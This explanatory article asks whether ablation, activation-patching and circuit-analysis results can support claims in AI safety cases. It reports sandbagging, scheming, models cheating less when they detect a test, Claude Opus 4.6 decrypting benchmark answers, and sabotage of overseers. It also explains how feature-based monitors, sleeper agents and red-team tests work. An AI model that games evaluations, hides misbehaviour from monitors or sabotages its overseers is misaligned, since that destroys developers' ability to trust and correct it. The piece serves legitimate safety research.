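# Can ablation and activation-patching evidence support claims in AI safety cases?

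## What is a safety case, and what inside a model could be evidence for one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor. An independent reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers also write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

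The evidence in AI safety cases has so far come mainly from tests of a model's behaviour. Researchers can also switch off or swap parts inside a model and measure how its behaviour changes. Whether these results can support a safety case depends on what standards the evidence must meet and on how models work internally.

### The parts of a safety case

Unlike a test report or a checklist of good practices, a safety case has to explain why the information in it is enough. According to Buhl and colleagues, the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe within a stated scope, which specifies the model, its safeguards and who can use it.

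A safety case starts with a top-level claim, which is usually too broad to test. The developer breaks it into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to bear on it. The argument justifies the step from one level to the next. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that bridges what we know or assume and the claim under investigation.

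Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through an example about hacking. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can measure that directly, so the developer lists the ways in which the model could add to the risk and argues that each is acceptable. One item on the list is that the model might help a technically minded amateur attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity would. No laboratory can stage that either. So the developer substitutes a claim about a stand-in: with the model's help, the amateur still falls short of apprentice level on a set of practice hacking challenges. The scores on those challenges are the evidence. (The example is useful for its form. Models' hacking abilities have grown a great deal since 2024.)

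Each step in this chain depends on an assumption. The list of risks has to be complete, and the practice challenges have to resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues include such assumptions in the case as side-claims, along with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, or the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

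*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the standard distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, someone gives the model better tools, and the amateur now passes the challenges. An undercutting defeater only removes the reason for believing the claim. For example, if the model was sandbagging, its low score isn't evidence of what it can or can't do.

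Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model is not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. This claim follows if two premises are true. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a working grasp of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

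*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on this case for three months. They challenged the premise about stealth by citing accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths, but one good counter-example is enough to put the premise in doubt. The premise about Gemini's abilities rests on tests of behaviour. The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the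 case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it as research.

### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases grew out of British accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces their history across six industries. After the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced a licensing scheme that required a safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987, the Clapham accident of 1988 and then privatisation led to the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations of 1994.

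Aviation belongs only partly on the list, though writers on AI often include it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for military aircraft, but the certification of civil airliners does not require them, and civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate.

In all these regimes, regulators used to write detailed technical rules, and a company showed safety by complying. Now the regulator sets a goal, and the company has to argue that it has met that goal by whatever means suit its technology. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that this works better than regulation without safety cases. Industries adopted safety cases because spelling out the reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it unspoken.

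A safety case can also go badly wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the contractors had left 40% of the identified risks without proper mitigation, including the one that caused the fire. He called the result "paper safety". He considered safety cases invaluable when people use them to think, but wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe.

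Safety cases appeal to people working on frontier AI mostly because they are flexible. The technology changes too fast for a rulebook, and developers know their systems better than any regulator does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind had committed by 2025 to producing safety cases for future systems that cross set capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing very similar documents.

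In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers tend to argue for safety only after the model exists, on the ground that testing found no sufficiently serious problems. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that passing tests is only part of the argument for its safety.

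The comparison is fair, but an engine's designers know what each part is for, whereas the developers of an AI model design the training process that produces its abilities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out these mechanisms after training.

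### The parts of a transformer

But people did design the overall layout, and it is fairly simple. Most frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers.

Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list. The next layer therefore receives a running sum, called the residual stream, of everything the layers have contributed so far.

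Each layer computes using attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At the word "she", for example, a head might copy information from a name several words earlier. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple function to get a single number, its activation. The larger the activation, the more strongly the neuron pushes the stream in a direction fixed during training. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of the heads and neurons.

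After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", the model is about 7.4 times as likely to produce "yes" as "no". The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

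Frontier models are far larger than GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

Because each part adds its output to a shared sum, an experimenter can remove one part's contribution (ablation) or replace it with a value from a different run (activation patching), then let the rest of the model run. The layout doesn't show what each part responds to, because training determines that. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in the activations that they take to represent one concept and that may span many neurons.

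### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural evidence is about what a model does, including the answers it gives, the actions it takes, and any reasoning it writes out, since that text is also output. Internal evidence is about the activations and weights that produce the output. All the evidence in the hacking example above is behavioural.

Behavioural testing is enough for many claims. If the claim is that a model cannot do something, seriously trying to make the model do it is a reasonable test. But arguments from inability stop working as models improve. A developer then has to argue either that safeguards will contain the model or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. The second argument has to cover situations that nobody has tested, so it assumes that behaviour in tests represents behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a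 study of 37 open models, points out that this assumption usually goes unstated.

But models can often tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a blatant case. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score no longer measured its ability to search.

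One safety worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and recent models show some evidence of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

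Other results differ. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted performance in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier studies, whose results are also mixed. In one, strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or deleting written remarks about being tested barely changed the answers.

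Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more or less safe than it is. This undercuts the test result as evidence for a safety case, because the assessor cannot tell how far, or even in which direction, recognition has moved it. More tests of the same sort do not obviously help, because the model may recognise those too. This is the main reason for wanting evidence from inside the model.

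Developers have begun to collect evidence from inside models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools go through transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

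A readout alone cannot supply that estimate. It shows that a pattern of activation is present when the model makes its choice, but the model might have made the same choice without it. To find out, someone has to intervene by suppressing the pattern, running the model again and comparing the results. Suppose the model behaves just as well with the pattern suppressed. A developer would like to cite this in a safety case as evidence that the model was not behaving well only because it was being tested. But the experimenter may have suppressed the wrong thing, or only part of the right thing, or the result may hold only for the prompts in the experiment. What must be true for an experiment on a model's parts to support a claim about its safety?

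## How do ablation, activation patching and circuit analysis work?

In both ablation and activation patching, researchers overwrite some of a model's activations partway through a run and see how the output changes. The methods differ in which activations they overwrite and what they put there instead.

One task, indirect object identification, can illustrate most of these methods. A competent model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The task is trivial for a frontier model, but GPT-2 small can do it too, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes it as one of the most studied tasks in the field. Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive difference means the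 model favours the right name.

### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. Four kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which for an attention head means leaving it out of the running sum. This is the simplest choice, but 0 is not a neutral value. Suppose a head always writes either 4 or 6 in some direction of the residual stream, depending on the prompt, and training has adapted the later layers to receiving about 5. Zero ablation removes the information in the difference between 4 and 6, but it also removes the constant 5, without which the later layers may not work normally. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments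 and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, which would be 5 if 4 and 6 are equally common. The later layers then receive roughly their usual input, without the information that distinguished one prompt from another. What is removed depends on the set of prompts, because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes information that varies across the set and preserves information that is constant. For example, every sentence like the one about Mary and John contains one name twice, so an average over such sentences would preserve that fact, which the model needs for the task. To remove that information, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

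Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another randomly chosen prompt and averages the results over many draws. In the example, it inserts 4 or 6, which the model produces, rather than the mean of 5, which never occurs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations.

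Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the fourth kind. They point out that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never came up in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To keep it small, optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least harm:

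a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, output of the full model)

Here L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson start from the mean activation and adjust it step by step until L stops falling. Any replacement chosen without regard to the prompt must do at least as much damage as this one, so they attribute any extra damage to spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 11% of the damage zero ablation did for the median component.

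### Activation patching

A single activation can carry several kinds of information, and ablation disturbs all of them. Activation patching is more selective because researchers take the replacement activation from a prompt chosen to differ from the original in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where it handles the language.

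*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure's three runs as follows. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers store its activations and record a logit difference of 4.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researchers change the second "John" to "Sally". Nothing in the sentence now favours Mary over John, and the logit difference is 0.
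3. **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted sentence again, but at one attention head the researchers overwrite the activation with the one they stored from the clean run. The logit difference comes out at 3.

The score compares the patched run with the other two:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75

The example is close to real cases. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupt the sentence this way in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and report that the two names then become about equally likely. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on clean sentences.

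A score of 0.75 means that restoring this head's clean activation recovers three quarters of the logit difference that the corruption removed. The scores need not add up to 1, so they are not each head's share of the total effect, and another head could score 0.6 on the same pair of sentences. The stored activation also reflects what earlier layers computed in the clean run, so a head near the end can score highly just by passing on their result. The score doesn't predict the effect of ablating the head in the clean run, or how the head behaves on other sentences.

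The score would be different if it were calculated from probabilities. With a logit difference of 3, "Mary" gets 95% of the probability that the two names share, compared with 98% in the clean run and 50% in the corrupted one, so the same patch restores 94% of the gap in probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide components that push against the right answer. Patching in one of these components can give a score below 0.

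The result also depends on what the corruption changes. Changing "John" to "Sally" removes the repetition of a name, so the experiment finds components that respond to repetition. If the researchers wrote "Mary gave a drink to" instead, the right answer would become "John", and the experiment would find components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Patching does not detect components that respond in the same way to both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that names the country led by Angela Merkel or by Joe Biden. Patching between the two prompts finds components that distinguish the leaders, but not components that encode that the answer should be a country. A component with no measured effect may therefore still matter for the behaviour.

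Researchers can patch at any scale, from the whole residual stream at one layer down to a single neuron or feature. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components and then narrowing down.

### Noising and denoising

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the example, is called denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, researchers instead copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

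Noising and denoising can give very different results. Suppose noising the head from the example lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3.5. That is compatible with its denoising score of 0.75, because another head may supply the same information in the clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with two arrangements of three components, in which A and B feed into C. If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run (denoising) doesn't recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone in the clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour. The same is true of B, so noising identifies both components and denoising misses them. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, so denoising identifies both. Noising misses them, because corrupting either does no harm while the other is intact.

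Like noising, ablation damages a run that was going well, and a backup component can hide the effect of either. Noising is also a common default. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, uses it unless the user changes the setting, and recommends zero ablation when no suitable pair of prompts exists.

### Steering

Steering adds something to an activation instead of replacing it. Researchers first need a direction that represents a concept. One way to get it is to average the activations on prompts where the concept is present and subtract the average on prompts where it is absent. While the model runs, they then compute:

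new activation = old activation + strength × direction

A positive strength turns the concept up and a negative one turns it down. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions honesty and harmlessness as concepts developers might want to turn up. Researchers can use the same method to turn down a model's internal representation of being tested.

To zero-ablate a feature, researchers remove exactly as much of its direction as the activation contains. They can also turn the feature down by steering, which subtracts a chosen amount and so can leave some of the feature in place or overshoot into its opposite. Mueller and colleagues count steering as activation patching in the broad sense, but note that it can push activations outside the model's normal range. If the behaviour then changes, the direction can influence it, but the change doesn't show how much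 the model relied on that direction at its ordinary strength.

### The indirect-object circuit

Patching one component at a time gives a score for each component. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the components work together. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers claim carries out one task.

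Wang and colleagues identified the best-known circuit by hand, for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. They first looked for attention heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each step they also examined which words each head drew information from.

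The result was a three-step procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to reduce the final heads' attention to "John". The final heads, called name movers, then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated each one attending to a single name. That name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

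The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Since each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, the circuit covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. Some classes don't fit the three-step description. One makes the right answer less likely, and another consists of backup heads, which normally do something else and move names only when the researchers ablate the name movers.

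Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But they left all the neuron layers running, and the model cannot do the task if they ablate every neuron layer after the first. The 26 heads therefore produced the 87% together with a large part of the network that nobody had explained.

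The circuit can also be used to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

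### How to score a circuit

Later work mostly scores circuits with two ratios. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give them in a form that follows the same logic as the patching score. Let m stand for the average logit difference. Then:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

completeness = (m(circuit ablated) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

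For faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. For completeness, they ablate the circuit itself and see how much the rest of the model can still do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. So, despite the name, a low completeness score is good. (Usage varies: in Barez, Wu and colleagues' *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high completeness is good.)

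Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the fully ablated model's is 0. If the circuit alone reaches 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model alone reaches 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

Both scores are needed because a model may have more than one circuit for the same task. If either of two identical circuits can produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will measure a perfect faithfulness of 1. Completeness will also be 1, the worst result, because the other circuit still produces the answer. Completeness is the more relevant score for a developer who wants to claim that a model has no other way to produce some behaviour.

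Wang and colleagues tested completeness more strictly by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checking whether the two still performed alike. When they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, the gap between the two stayed small. When they searched for the heads whose removal would make the gap largest, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well in normal operation, but not after every removal of heads.

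Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the ablation removes components that suppressed the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are simultaneously small, necessary and sufficient, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers automated the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces the clean activation with a corrupted one and measures how much further the output moves from the full model's. If the increase is below a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

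Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to produce a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well on other tasks. The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which ACDC visited the edges.

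It is also slow, because every edge needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by Hanna and colleagues' count, so testing each of them on 1,000 prompts would take over 32 million runs. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

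If the clean activation is 6, the corrupted one is 4 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is a drop of 1 in the logit difference. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this method to edges. For each pair of prompts, two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once, give an estimate for every edge in the model. Overall, the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, but its estimates of effect size matched real patching results only weakly on the one task where Syed and colleagues compared the two (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit).

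A gradient can mislead because it measures the slope at only one point. Suppose the logit difference stays at 4 while an activation falls from 6 to 5, then drops to 1 as the activation falls to 4. The gradient at 6 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but actually patching the activation from 6 to 4 would lower the logit difference by 3. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), addresses this by averaging the gradients measured at blends of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions. They found that five blends were enough. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. But on the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

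Gradient methods have since become standard. Mueller and colleagues compared methods by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best. Mask optimisation trains on-off switches for the edges while penalising the number left on. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average on this benchmark. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses EAP-IG for all its circuits, and in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-IG clearly beat a newer variant designed to improve on it. RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before computing the gradients, is a stronger competitor. Arora and colleagues found it the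 best attribution method on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, and it needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

Another recent approach, Circuit Tracer, swaps the model's neuron layers for a substitute built from features, then maps how those features influence one another on a single prompt. The maps are easier to read, but Barez and colleagues caution that the substitute approximates the original, so a map may show only part of the mechanism.

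Interventions are still necessary because an attribution score only estimates what a patch would do. Researchers have to run ablations on the real model to find out whether a circuit is faithful, as Arora and colleagues do for every circuit they report.

Researchers still use ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five small models. Repeated searches on the same task produced visibly different circuits that did the same job, so the circuit a search finds may not be the only one that works.

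Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared four circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model, with a separate measurement for the sentences the model gets wrong. The figures below are for mean ablation. Edge Pruning is a form of mask optimisation.

| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Share of the model's errors reproduced |
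|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.96 | 15% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 12% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 42% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 11% |

(The hand-made circuit scores higher here than Wang and colleagues' 87%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because theirs does not subtract the fully ablated baseline.)

All four circuits agreed with the model more than 97% of the time when it was right, but usually gave the correct answer when it was wrong. GPT-2 small makes mistakes on under 1% of these sentences, so failing to reproduce them barely changes an average such as faithfulness. A circuit can therefore score close to 1 and still lack the parts that produce rare failures, which are often what a safety case is about. Zhang and colleagues were able to find missing parts in this case. They added 63 combinations of head and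 position to the hand-made circuit, chosen for their effect on the errors. On new sentences, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

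## What would such experiments have to show in a safety case?

An ablation or patching experiment produces a measurement, such as a change in logit difference on a set of prompts. A safety case needs claims about how a model will behave in use. Developers might use these measurements to support four kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest:

1. Effect claim: this component affects this behaviour on these inputs.
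2. Test-validity claim: the result of a behavioural test is not an artefact of evaluation awareness.
3. Necessity claim: a dangerous behaviour cannot occur unless this feature is active.
4. Absence claim: the model contains no mechanism for the behaviour at all.

### What each claim requires

These experiments measure effects directly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on their statistics, treats a claim about an effect as a claim about the average over a stated population of interventions. In activation patching, researchers define that population by the pairs of prompts and, if they test many components, by how they choose the components. Suppose ablating a feature stops a model from inserting a security flaw into code in 98 of 100 test runs. The average effect is large, so the claim about the effect is well supported. But a developer who wants to rule out the flaw should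 care more about the other two runs, in which the model inserted it even with the feature ablated.

A test-validity claim is a claim that a model's good behaviour in a test did not result from detecting the test. Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 tests, and still commits none when the developer suppresses a direction in its activations thought to represent being tested. The result would be the same if the intervention had failed, for example because the direction represented only a formal style that many test prompts share. So the developer also needs to try the intervention on a positive control, a model already known to behave worse when it does not detect a test. If the intervention brings out the bad behaviour in that model, the lack of change in the first one is more informative. The tests could still be unrepresentative in other ways.

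A necessity claim covers every case, so a single act of sabotage without the feature refutes it. Developers would want such a claim so they could build a monitor that watches for the feature. A feature that accompanied sabotage every time without causing it would work just as well, but researchers can only check the cases they have. The feature is more likely to appear in new cases if the model uses it to carry out sabotage than if it accompanied the old ones by coincidence, and ablation helps researchers tell which is true. Ablation doesn't settle how sensitive the monitor has to be. A model might use a feature at a strength too low to trigger the alarm, in which case ablating the feature would stop the sabotage but the monitor would miss it.

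A claim that the mechanism is absent would make the monitor unnecessary, but it would require a nearly full account of the model's computation, because any unexplained part could contain the mechanism. Some researchers hoped to support such claims through "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. The list would have to be complete and match what the model really computes. Even the hand-built circuit for the indirect-object task falls well short of this, because it leaves GPT-2 small's neuron layers unexplained. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient even for the main failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

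### The ASL-4 interpretability sketch

The most explicit proposal for a safety case of this kind relies on a necessity claim. It appears in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Roger Grosse published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in November 2024. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is a category in Anthropic's safety policy that the post describes as covering models that could, for example, enable catastrophic misuse or do AI research autonomously. Grosse offered the sketches as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and wrote them as if Anthropic had already run the experiments and obtained good results.

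The interpretability sketch covers sabotage, in which a model secretly damages the organisation it works for or undermines the people and systems overseeing it. Its central claim is that the model cannot do either without triggering a monitor on its features. Triggering the monitor leads to a detailed analysis of the session.

To build the monitor, the developer extracts features with a sparse autoencoder or a similar method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The developer then looks for features linked to deception, malign planning or harmful intent, partly by seeing which ones activate when someone instructs the model to misbehave or perturbs it to make it misbehave.

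Grosse sorts these features into two groups. Features of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never activate in normal use. If they activate more than a handful of times in deployment, inside or outside the company, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts. Deception is a likely example, since bluffing in a game is acceptable.

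In the sketch, the evidence for the monitor comes from three model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. When the developer deactivates the features of concern in each one, the harmful behaviour stops. This supports an effect claim about those three models, and Grosse uses it as part of the argument for a necessity claim about a fourth, the model the developer wants to deploy.

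In another experiment, on evaluation awareness, the developer steers truth-related features to make the model confident either that it is being tested or that it is in real use with nobody watching. This should show whether its behaviour depends on which it believes. The result would support a separate claim that the model cannot adjust its apparent abilities or motives to the situation without getting caught.

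The sketch requires the developer never to use the monitored features in training, since that could teach the model to misbehave without activating them. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own activations without any such training signal, but adds that a real safety case would have to justify that assumption.

Red-blue games then test the method as a whole. A red team tries to produce a misaligned model that can defect in a particular context without the developer's tests detecting it. One option is a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. This is a harder test for the monitor than model organisms its designers chose, because the red team looks for cases the monitor will miss. Anthropic has since run a somewhat similar exercise. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged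 neither of two benign models. But those saboteurs acted overtly, while a red team would train its model to avoid detection.

Grosse concedes that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Grosse acknowledges several problems with the interpretability sketch: reliable features of high concern are difficult to find, features may not separate harmful contexts from benign ones, and model organisms may not resemble models that become misaligned in realistic ways. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes further constraints that Anthropic found while working on an actual model and that hypothetical exercises had missed.

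### Would ablating model organisms be enough?

A commenter on the post asked why ablation studies would justify so much confidence. If deactivating a feature stops a model organism from doing something dangerous, that is some evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour always needs the feature. A different combination of features might also produce sabotage, the developer might have missed a relevant feature, or sabotage might depend on something that isn't well described as a feature. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models became more intelligent and found more ways to commit sabotage, which is also when the precautions would start to matter.

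According to a reply, the evidence would be strong if the feature were necessary in every case of defection across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it with very little optimisation on those cases. The person replying would then be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. If each catch gave the developer convincing proof and led to a shutdown, less than a fifth of the risk would remain.

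The condition about optimisation is needed because a long enough search can succeed by accident. Suppose that ablating an irrelevant feature has a 1% chance of stopping the bad behaviour in any one organism, simply by disrupting the model. If the chances are independent, the feature will pass in all three organisms one time in a million. A developer who searches through a million irrelevant features should therefore expect about one to pass by chance. The same three results would be strong evidence if the developer had chosen a single feature in advance, based on other evidence. Another participant had a similar worry that a set of classifiers could overfit to the organisms and stop them misbehaving without generalising to anything else.

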